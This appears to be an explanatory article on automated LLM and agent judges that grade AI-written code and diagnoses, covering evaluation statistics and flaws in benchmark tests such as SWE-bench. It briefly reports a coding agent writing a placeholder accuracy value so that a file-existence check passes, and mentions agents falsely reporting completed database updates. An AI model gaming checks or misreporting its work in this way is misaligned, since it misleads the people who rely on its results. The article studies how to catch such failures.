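# Checking AI-generated code and medical diagnoses with automated judges: what evidence can settle and what it cannot

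## What is an automated judge, and what does it mean to check an output against evidence?

An automated judge is a program, usually built on a large language model, that grades the work of another AI system. It receives an output, such as code or a proposed diagnosis, and returns a score, a preference between two candidates, or a verdict of right or wrong. Developers use automated judges because people cannot grade AI output as fast as models produce it. Some judges only read what they are given. Others first gather evidence by running the code, opening a file or searching a clinical guideline, which matters most when an output is fluent but wrong.

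### Two wrong answers that read well

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems that researchers use to test code-writing models. One problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, report ChatGPT's attempt, which their conference poster prints in full. The function first converts both lists to sets and keeps what they share, which also removes any duplicates. It stores the overlap as a list called `common_elems` and sorts it. Its last line then hands back the result:

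```python
return list(set(common_elems))
```

The function passes HumanEval's tests. For example, it returns [2,3] when given [5,3,2,8] and [3,2]. But its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets do not preserve order, so when both inputs are [6,8,1], it returns [8,1,6] instead of [1,6,8].

The tests miss this almost by accident. In a small set, the standard Python interpreter places whole numbers according to their remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2 and 3 therefore come out in order, while 8 has remainder zero and comes out before 1 and 6. A reader who knows that sets are unordered may well suspect the last line, but running the code confirms the error by returning the wrong list.

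The diagnostic example comes from Microsoft AI's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an exercise in requesting information. The diagnosing system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must request everything else, question by question and test by test, from a second language model that has the case file. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, given a minimal prompt, pursued antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

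In its first round, Microsoft's own system, in which a language model plays a panel of doctors, considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted to drinking it. Lab tests for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body makes from isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of many sanitizers. The correct diagnosis cost $795. Antibiotic toxicity is a real condition that a model can argue for convincingly, and a grader working from a chart that never mentioned sanitizer would have had little evidence against that diagnosis.

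### LLM judges and agent judges

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the LLM judge as a function of two things:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under judgment, C is the context that someone supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include the task description, a rubric (a written list of criteria), or a reference answer (the answer recorded as correct). It may also include evidence, such as a test log or a laboratory report. The judge cannot add to C, so if the decisive fact is missing, it can rely only on its training.

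In the coding case, x is ChatGPT's function and C is the instruction to return sorted unique common elements. Suppose C also includes a log of the HumanEval tests that the function passed. The judge reads the code, follows the intersection and the sort, and must then work out what the last line does. It may reject the function if it applies what it learned about Python sets, but it will accept if it treats the final conversion as a harmless way to remove duplicates. The log makes acceptance more likely, even though every entry is accurate.

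An agent judge gathers further evidence before its verdict. You and colleagues describe it as a loop:

```text
aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)            choose an action, given the current state
oₜ = Ω(aₜ)                observe what the action returns
sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)      update the state
ŷ = g(s_T)                give a verdict when the checking ends
```

The initial state s₀ contains the output being judged and any context the judge starts with. The policy π selects each action, and Ω is the system that carries it out, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a database.

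To check the same function, the judge might first run the code on [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] (action a₀). The interpreter returns [2,3], and the judge records a pass in s₁. Because the last line of the code uses a set, the judge next runs the code with [6,8,1] as both inputs. The interpreter returns [8,1,6] (observation o₁), which is not sorted as the instruction requires, so the judge records a failure in s₂ and rejects the function. The rejection is based on the interpreter's output, so it does not depend on the model's recollection of how sets behave.

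The loop adds new ways to fail. If the judge had stopped after its first action, it would have accepted the function and had an execution result to cite. You and colleagues warn that a judge can check the wrong claim or misread what a tool returns, and that the verdict may then look well supported when it is not. In their comparison of small judge models, agentic methods also did not consistently improve scores. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs with objective correctness labels, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best judge that only reasoned scored 67.7%. On RM-Bench, the same agentic judge led by almost ten points. Both benchmarks use fixed pairs of answers, so they are a weak test of whether a judge can find missing evidence.

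The survey's definition of an agent judge is also rather broad, since it includes models that criticise one another's grades without consulting anything outside the text. Such a debate may expose a careless reading, but it could not have revealed what the patient drank. For questions of evidence, the narrower definition is more useful because it requires an agent judge to obtain information that the supplied material does not contain.

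You et al. distinguish two kinds of missing information: the state of the world, such as the result of running a program or the contents of a file, and knowledge the model lacks, such as the current dose of a drug or a revised guideline. A judge can often obtain both when checking code. When checking a diagnosis, it can usually retrieve the guideline, but it cannot draw blood, and it can question the patient only if someone has built a way to do so.

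Automated grading is older than both designs. Earlier metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words and phrases that an output shared with a reference text, which worked poorly for open-ended answers. Yu (2025) describes later work in *When AIs Judge AIs*. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers and found that its preferences resembled people's. Other groups had several models debate a grade, and Zhuge and colleagues then built an agent judge to assess AI coding agents. Medical researchers quickly adopted automated judges, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 eligible studies from January 2023 to February 2026.

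### A match, an expert's approval, and the truth

People who report that a judge is "accurate" may be addressing whether the output matches a reference answer, whether it matches expert opinion, or whether it is true.

Even matching a proposed diagnosis to a published one can be hard. Two doctors may write "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" for the same patient, so comparing the wording is not enough. Nori and colleagues gave their judge the published diagnosis, the case file and a rubric written by physicians. The judge accepted a proposed diagnosis if treatment would stay largely the same. This procedure checks whether the two descriptions agree in substance, but it does not re-examine the published diagnosis.

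Reference answers contain errors too. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, affecting 11% of its problems. One of these solutions, which checks whether a date is valid, is missing a pair of brackets, so its rule for 30-day months rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. A correct program accepts that date, so a judge that accurately compares its output with the reference's will mark the program wrong.

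When no answer is on record, researchers usually check outputs against expert opinion, and for convenience they often treat that opinion as the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume that the human graders agree or have a protocol for settling disagreements, and they define a correct response as one that humans judge correct. This assumption is reasonable for a statistics paper, but in medicine it can fail badly. The 21 physicians whom Nori and colleagues recruited reached the published diagnosis in 19.9% of their cases on average, so a judge that reproduced their opinions perfectly would have endorsed the wrong diagnosis about four times in five. The physicians were generalists, the study barred them from using search engines, and the journal selects its cases for difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary practice.

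The truth, or ground truth, is the fact that a verdict is meant to match, such as whether the code does what its user asked or which disease the patient has. Because nobody has direct access to it, people use a reference standard, which is the best available procedure for establishing the truth but can still be wrong. Examples include a thorough test suite for code and a biopsy for a diagnosis.

### What makes evidence useful

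Evidence can help a judge only if it is independent of the output and would likely look different if the output were wrong.

Independence fails most clearly when a model writes its own test. If ChatGPT had run its function on [6,8,1] and saved the result as the expected answer, the test would pass even if that result were wrong, because it would only compare the function with its own earlier output. A model's reasoning for a diagnosis has the same defect, since it comes from the same source as the diagnosis and a more persuasive version adds no new fact. A second model's opinion is more independent because it is a separate reading, but Li and colleagues list as a risk that medical judges may share failure modes with the models they evaluate.

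Even fully independent evidence can miss an error, so evidence has to be matched to the particular error being checked for. HumanEval's tests were written without knowledge of ChatGPT's function. But given [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], the function returns [2,3] whether or not its last line scrambles the order, so passing this test doesn't distinguish the correct function from the faulty one. The test does rule out other mistakes, such as returning every element of both lists.

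The same holds in medical diagnosis. A patient's confusion is a fact that no model invented, but antibiotic toxicity and alcohol poisoning can both cause it. Raised acetone is much more likely after drinking isopropyl alcohol than after taking an antibiotic. The patient's admission also supports alcohol poisoning, but it came in reply to a leading question, so it is good to have the laboratory result as well.

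The strength of an observation as evidence can be measured by dividing its probability if the output is right by its probability if the output is wrong. A ratio of 1 means the observation gives no reason to change one's mind about the output, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A judge's verdict is evidence, and two numbers describe how good that evidence is. Judge sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and judge specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. A "positive" result here means that the judge accepted the output as correct, whereas a positive medical test normally signals disease. High sensitivity therefore means few false alarms, and high specificity means few missed errors.

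A judge needs both sensitivity and specificity. As Lee and colleagues point out, a judge that accepts every output has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any system it grades would appear 100% accurate.

Their main illustration is less extreme: a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share that the judge accepts is, on average,

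p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If half of the outputs are correct, this judge accepts 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them. If only a fifth are correct, it accepts 42%, more than double the true share. If more than 75% are correct, it accepts less than the true share, so the system looks worse than it is.

When q₁ and q₀ are known, the equation can be solved for θ, which removes the bias from the overall score. Estimating them requires outputs that humans have also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such outputs narrow the 95% confidence interval for θ to a width of less than 0.1. The correction does not make individual verdicts more reliable. If half of all outputs are correct, 75% of those this judge accepts are correct, but if only a tenth are correct, that share falls to 25% for the same judge.

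Many studies report agreement between a judge and a human instead. The raw percentage misleads when both raters accept nearly everything, because they will then agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against language models, gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters voted independently, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

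Take two raters who each accept 90% of outputs and who agree on 85%. By chance both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the outputs and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The counts for 200 outputs show why it is so low:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 165 | 15 |
| **Rater A rejects** | 15 | 5 |

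Each rater rejects 20 outputs, but only 5 of those are the same. The 85% figure doesn't show this small overlap, which matters to anyone who wants a judge to catch errors.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the same two raters each accepted half of the outputs and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and *AdversaBench* cites them on cases where judges agree on most outputs but kappa is still very low. A low kappa on a lopsided sample may reflect the sample as much as the judges, so it helps to see the full table of counts.

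A high kappa has a different weakness because kappa measures agreement between two raters without comparing either to a reference standard. Two judges built on the same model could both accept the scrambled list and antibiotic toxicity without lowering their kappa.

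## What can a judge establish by inspecting and running code?

A judge of code can observe facts about the program directly, so it need not rely only on agreement between judges, which cannot show that a program works. Some checks, such as looking for a file, take almost no effort. Others require a machine with the right packages and data, and test inputs that someone has to write.

### Six observations, from cheap to costly

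ChatGPT's list function, which returns the right elements in a scrambled order, shows how far each observation reaches:

| Observation | What it proves | Result for the list function |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists | Something is at the required path | Pass |
| The code compiles | The text follows the grammar of the language | Pass |
| The types check | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, as far as the checker can tell | Pass: lists go in and a list comes out |
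| Static analysis is clean | The code contains none of the fault patterns that the tool knows | Probably a pass: turning a list into a set is ordinary Python |
| The given tests pass | The code returned the expected results on those inputs, on that machine | Pass on HumanEval's tests |
| Tests written by the judge pass | The same, for inputs that the judge chose | Fail on [6,8,1] |

The first four observations do not require running the program. A type checker's result covers even inputs that nobody has tried, but the property it checks is coarse. For example, a sorted list and a scrambled one both pass as lists. A test can check the order, but only for the inputs it contains.

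A failed test usually proves more than a passed one. One wrong result shows that the function is faulty, provided the expected result is right, but a hundred passes don't show that it works on other inputs. Only a formal proof could cover them all. Crashes need more careful interpretation, because a program with no faults may still stop if the judge's machine lacks a package or a network connection.

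Checks that are quick to run are also easy to pass without doing the work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes part of a log in which OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had to build an object detector and save its accuracy to a text file. The agent drafted a script that sets the accuracy to 0.0 and writes that number to the required file, with a comment saying that the real calculation should replace it. Once the script has run, a judge that only checks whether the file exists will accept the result, while one that reads the script will find the placeholder without running anything.

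### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

That log comes from the experiment from which agent judges got their name. In October 2024, Zhuge and colleagues at Meta and the Saudi university KAUST asked whether an agent could replace people in grading the work of coding agents. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

Zhuge and colleagues wrote a benchmark called DevAI, which consists of 55 small AI-development tasks. Each task has a plain-language request, a list of requirements (365 across all tasks), and some optional preferences. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent has to forecast shop sales. It must load a dataset, split it into training and test data, train and save a forecasting model, plot the forecasts, and build an HTML report with interactive elements. The model depends on the split, which depends on the dataset, and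 the interactive elements come at the end of the chain. They scored each requirement twice, once on its own and once with credit only if the agent had also met its prerequisites.

Three open-source agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted the tasks using GPT-4o, with 30 minutes per task. The researchers kept the files each agent left behind and a log of its steps. Human graders found that GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met over 40% of the requirements when each requirement was judged on its own, and about 29% when a requirement counted only if those it depended on were also met. Each completed one of the 55 tasks. MetaGPT met 22% and 7% by the same two measures and completed no tasks. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are now mainly useful for testing the judges.

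The researchers designed eight modules for their agent judge and kept five. One requirement in the sales task is that `src/data_loader.py` splits the data into training and test sets. To check it, the judge would proceed as follows:

1. The *graph* module maps the project's files and the dependencies between them.
2. The *locate* module compares the requirement with the project's structure and returns up to five file paths, in this case `src/data_loader.py`.
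3. The *read* module opens those files. It can handle 33 formats, including images and videos.
4. The *retrieve* module goes through the coding agent's log, finds the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved the files, and extracts any error messages.
5. The *ask* module passes the requirement and the collected evidence to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and gives a short reason.

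None of the eight modules, as the paper describes them, runs code. The judge's only information about execution comes from the coding agent's log, if there is one. The log could show that a script ended in an error, but the judge couldn't run the script on a new input. You et al. list the system among judges that execute code, but the original description does not support this.

### Human consensus as the reference standard

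Three of the paper's authors, all AI experts, graded the agents' work. They first worked alone with few instructions, which took 58 hours in total. Pairs of graders disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The three then met and debated their differences until they agreed on every requirement, which took another 28.5 person-hours. That consensus served as the ground truth, although Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge it probably still contains errors.

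The graders also described how they worked, and little of that work involved running code. Grader 38bb accepted a code requirement only if the code ran and did what the task asked, but read the code instead when an earlier failure made it impossible to run. Grader cn9o ran nothing and judged the code by inspecting it. Grader 231a looked at the code, output files and log, and noted that running the code was unnecessary.

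Graders only had to look at the file to check a plot or report, and graders 38bb and 231a accepted a saved model if its file was not empty. Running the code therefore affected only the verdicts on code requirements, and it did so directly for only one of the three graders. The consensus does not distinguish verdicts based on running the code from those based on reading it.

The judges differed from this consensus on the following percentages of requirements:

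| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, without the log | 15.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| LLM judge, with the log | 31.1 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Agent judge, without the log | 11.5 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Agent judge, with the log | 7.9 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Grader 38bb | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Grader 231a | 7.9 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Grader cn9o | 16.7 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| Majority vote of the three graders | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

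For all three coding agents, the agent judge with the log came closer to the consensus than the average individual grader did. It beat the best grader only on OpenHands, by one or two requirements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent judge, because each grader had helped form the consensus. Of the three graders, 38bb, who ran code, was the closest to the consensus for every coding agent. But 231a was nearly as close without running any, and with only three graders the difference may just reflect how carefully each one worked.

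Most of the LLM judge's errors on OpenHands were false rejections. Without the log, it accepted 11.5% of the requirements and rejected the other 88.5%, while the humans accepted 42.9%. False rejections therefore exceeded false acceptances by 31.4 percentage points. Together they made up 39.6% of the requirements, so 35.5% were false rejections and 4.1% were false acceptances. The judge accepted about 17% of the requirements that the humans accepted (its sensitivity) and rejected about 93% of those they rejected (its specificity). The same calculation gives the agent judge a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 92%.

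With the log, the LLM judge accepted 43.2% of the requirements for OpenHands, almost exactly the same share as the human consensus. It still disagreed with the consensus on about 29% of them, but its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out in the total. Anyone who looked only at OpenHands' overall score would have thought this judge excellent. The MetaGPT column is misleading for another reason, which is that MetaGPT failed so many requirements that a judge that rejected every one would have agreed with the humans 78% of the time.

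Zhuge and colleagues also added the modules one at a time and measured agreement with the consensus on OpenHands. The *ask* module alone reached 65.0%. Adding *graph* raised this to 76.0%, *read* to 82.2% and *locate* to 90.4%, so most of the gain came from finding and opening the right files. Adding a module that searched the code for relevant snippets lowered agreement to 86.1%, and a better search method raised it only to 87.7%. The researchers dropped that module, as well as those for planning the judge's next steps and remembering earlier verdicts. They suspect that memory did harm because, after accepting one requirement, the judge was too likely to accept others that followed from it.

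Giving the judge the log made almost no difference on OpenHands, but on GPT-Pilot it raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6%. When the researchers cut off the end of GPT-Pilot's logs, agreement fell to 82.5%, lower than with no log. The last steps of a log usually describe the state the agent left the project in, so a judge that reads only the beginning may be evaluating an outdated version.

The human grading took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues priced at $1,297.50. The agent judge took about two hours and cost $30.58. The LLM judge took only 11 minutes but cost nearly as much, $29.63, because its input was not filtered for relevance. The price for human grading assumes a wage of $15 an hour, and few AI experts work for that, so the real saving is probably larger.

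The experiment is good evidence that a judge can reach the same conclusions about a project as careful readers, provided it finds the right files. It is much weaker evidence that a judge can tell whether code works, because the agent judge got its best result on OpenHands without any record of execution, and that result was measured against a panel that mostly read the code rather than running it.

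### Do tools improve verdicts?

Later judges do run code. Among 34 judges that use tools, You et al. counted 17 that execute code, more than use any other tool. One of these, CodeVisionary (2025), first works out what the request requires. It then collects evidence by running the program, applying static analysis, inspecting the user interface and searching the web. Several judge models then score the result.

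Even so, agent judges have no more consistent a lead on code than they had overall in the survey's comparison, which sets five of them against three judges that only reason. Besides RM-Bench and JudgeBench, it covers RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs for which the survey gives no separate code result. The judges scored as follows (in %):

| Judge | Type | RewardBench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, code |
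|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | agent | 89.1 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | agent | 87.6 | 54.5 | 49.2 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | agent | 82.9 | 52.4 | 42.5 |
| VerifiAgent | agent | 68.9 | 45.9 | 39.6 |
| Themis | agent | 52.0 | 53.9 | 48.0 |
| RRM | reasoning only | 82.2 | 56.7 | 61.9 |
| RM-R1 | reasoning only | 80.1 | 56.2 | 71.4 |
| Think-RM | reasoning only | 86.0 | 56.5 | 42.9 |

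TIR-Judge, which learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, leads the reasoning judges by 12 points on RM-Bench's code pairs. On JudgeBench's code pairs, it is level with RM-R1, which doesn't run code. The other four agent judges all score below 50% there, while guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The survey lists two of those four, Agentic Reward Model and VerifiAgent, as judges that execute code, so access to an interpreter doesn't by itself make a judge accurate on these pairs.

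However, these numbers don't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges use different underlying models, nearly all of them small (seven or eight billion parameters). You et al. also took some scores from the original papers and produced others themselves.

Their explanation is that fixed pairs of answers suit judges trained on preferences and reasoning, which seems right for code. When the whole program is a short function on the page, with no project folder to search or half-finished files to find, a strong reader can work out what it does, and running it mostly saves effort. A pair also reveals that one answer is better, whereas a single program comes with no indication of whether it contains an error.

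In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on cases where the decisive facts lie outside the text. They collected 516 records of agents working on 155 tasks, which involved web searches, files and databases, or office documents. For everything except the web searches, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the resulting files, tables or documents. They measured the judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an F1 of 1. Letting the judges use tools raised their average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72.

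An agent may report that it has updated a database when it hasn't, and a judge can't detect this by reading the report more carefully, so tools should help here. The reference standard is also more reliable than DevAI's. For files, databases and office documents, scripts checked the outcome and people then corrected the scripts' mistakes. But only two models served as agent judges, GPT-5 mini at low effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the tasks don't include code generation. The result applies best to questions such as whether a coding agent saved the right file, and less well to whether an algorithm is correct.

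### Judges that write their own tests

A judge that writes a test needs an input and a test oracle, meaning something that decides whether the program's result on that input is correct. For the list function the oracle is easy, because anyone can sort three numbers. For a hard competition problem, working out the right result may take as much skill as solving the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, avoid this difficulty by having the judge write only inputs. The judge runs many candidate programs on each input and compares their results with one another:

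```text
vᵢⱼ = number of candidates whose output on input j matches candidate i's
sᵢ  = number of inputs on which no candidate has a higher v than candidate i
```

The candidate with the highest total s wins.

Suppose the list problem has three candidates. A and B sort correctly, and C is ChatGPT's function. Given the lists [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], all three return [2,3], so each has an agreement score of 3 and gets a vote. When both lists are [6,8,1], A and B return [1,6,8] and score 2, while C returns [8,1,6] and scores 1. Only A and B get a vote this time, so they finish with two votes each and C finishes with one. If every input were like the first, the three candidates would tie, even after a thousand inputs.

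Ma and colleagues found that most random inputs are useless in this way. They had a Qwen3 model write 64 candidate programs per problem. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, they selected better programs with 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs, than with 64 random inputs.

They therefore trained a judge to look for inputs on which two programs return different outputs. The judge receives a problem and two candidate programs, can run them any number of times within its session, and then writes a small program that generates a test input. In the reinforcement-learning stage, its reward is 1 if the candidates' outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules. The penalty matters because a correct program may fail on an input it was never required to handle. Before this stage, they trained the judge on about 60,000 successful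 attempts by a larger model.

In a preliminary comparison, the trained judge's inputs beat random ones on all three benchmarks tested. They also beat the official inputs on the Olympiad problems, but did slightly worse than them on the other two benchmarks. In the full evaluation on five benchmarks, the method beat other ways of selecting programs by running them, by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Some of those other methods also have a model write the expected outputs, which Ma and colleagues consider expensive and unreliable for problems this hard.

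If two programs disagree on a valid input and the problem has only one right answer, the judge can establish without an oracle that at least one of the programs is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and taking a vote means assuming that the majority is right. If two of the three candidates had ended with the same conversion to a set, [8,1,6] would have won. This is a real danger when all the candidates come from one model, because they are likely to share coding patterns.

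The method also needs several candidates. A judge that receives a single program can still run it on any input, but it must get the expected result from the user's instructions, a trusted older version, or a test suite that someone else wrote.

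## When does passing the tests fail to show that code is right?

A test compares a program's result with an expected result, which someone or something has to supply. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour on a given input. A tester may get the expected result from a written specification or derive it from another source, such as an older version of the program. Some failures can be recognised without a specification, since a crash is wrong for almost any program. When none of this is enough, a person has to judge whether the result is correct.

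### Code whose right answer nobody knows

People write much scientific software because they can't work out the answer themselves. According to *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*, researchers who test a network simulator check the simulated values by eye and compare several implementations. Other implementations are often hard to get, and when two disagree, the tester is no better able than Ma and colleagues' voting judge to tell which one is wrong.

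Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, can test a program when nobody knows the correct output. It checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* gives the example of a program that counts how many RNA fragments in a sample come from each gene. Nobody knows the true counts for a real sample, but if the tester duplicates all of one gene's fragments in the data, the program should report twice as many for that gene, and it has a fault if it doesn't.

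The method also works on ChatGPT's list function, which returns [8,1,6] when both inputs are [6,8,1]. Suppose the tester has no idea what the right result is:

- Reversing the input lists should leave the result unchanged. The function returns [8,1,6] again, so this check misses the fault.
- Adding 2 to every input number should add 2 to every number in the result, which would give [10,3,8]. The function returns [8,10,3] instead, so it must be faulty.

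Metamorphic testing is only a partial oracle, because a program can satisfy every relation the tester thought of and still be wrong. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles in general as heuristics, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

### What a pass is worth

If the oracle can be wrong, a test suite can reject correct code and pass wrong code. Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 patches (proposed changes to existing code), of which 60% are correct. The tests reject 5% of the correct patches and pass 20% of the wrong ones. Then 570 of the 600 correct patches pass, and so do 80 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 650 patches that pass, 570 are correct, or about 88%.

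As with a judge's verdict, a pass means less when fewer of the outputs are right. If only 20% of the patches are right, 190 right ones and 160 wrong ones pass, so a passing patch is right about 54% of the time. The meaning of a failure changes too:

| Share of all patches that are right | Share of passing patches that are right | Share of failing patches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 2% |
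| 60% | 88% | 9% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% |

The main worry with a weak agent is wrong patches that pass, but more than a third of a very strong agent's failures in this example are correct patches that the tests reject. The table optimistically assumes that the error rates stay the same throughout. Real errors cluster, because one bad test can reject every correct solution to its task.

Researchers have measured both kinds of error most thoroughly on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a project's code and a description of a problem, usually a GitHub issue. The tests, which the agent doesn't see, come from the pull request (the submitted set of changes) that originally fixed the problem. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. Others must pass both before and after, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything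 else.

The developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix. SWE-bench uses them as the oracle for every other fix as well.

### Tests that reject correct code

Because some SWE-bench tests were unfair, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes problems that this review missed. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem they reported.

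The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task is to show Python type hints in diagrams drawn by a tool called pyreverse. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

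In a further 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks it didn't select in the same way. But the last row of the table above suggests that these are the tasks where we should expect bad tests.

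In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. By July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could read the code and run tests then examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

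Some of those defects make a task easier. The engineers identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% therefore counts both tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak. The detailed review did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so those may have other defects.

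Expert review of this kind is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried using LLM judges to audit the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and its tests, but not the project's code or the original fix. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct solution that competent developers might reasonably write without seeing the tests or the fix. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models judged that some of those solutions would fail.

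Among tasks that earlier evidence had classified as overly strict or fair, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the fair ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

One flagged task involves a date-picking widget in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The task is to stop the crash, but the test also requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A developer could just as well return the values the user submitted, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the test.

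A flag is only an opinion about a test, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by running code. They had Claude loosen the strict requirements on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, though, and on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed after forced loosening. The higher rate on flagged tasks is good evidence that the flags find real defects, but it doesn't show that every newly passing patch is correct.

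In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired that benchmark by hand. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours reviewing defects that automated audits had flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix wrote a solution from the new text. The rewritten task went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks whether the instructions contain enough information to pass the tests, but other correct solutions could still fail.

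In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Many of the repairs were to the setup for running the tests, such as scripts that ran a project's entire test suite and then timed out. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Discarding tasks can also raise scores, but a result that high makes it unlikely that the earlier failures mostly reflected limits in the best agents' abilities.

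### Tests that accept wrong code

A wrong patch that passes the tests is easier to expose than a correct one that fails them, because a single additional test can show that the patch is wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to add tests to SWE-bench. It found errors in 92 of the 584 passing patches it examined from SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) and in 170 of 599 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark (28.4%).

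These rates depend heavily on which patches the researchers examined. In a later comparison covering all 500 Verified tasks, UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of 11,041 passing patches, about 1%, because they made the checks stricter on only ten tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer changed in the pull request, so it can miss a patch that breaks something other files test. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the passing patches from three coding agents against every available test file in each project, and an average of 7.8% failed.

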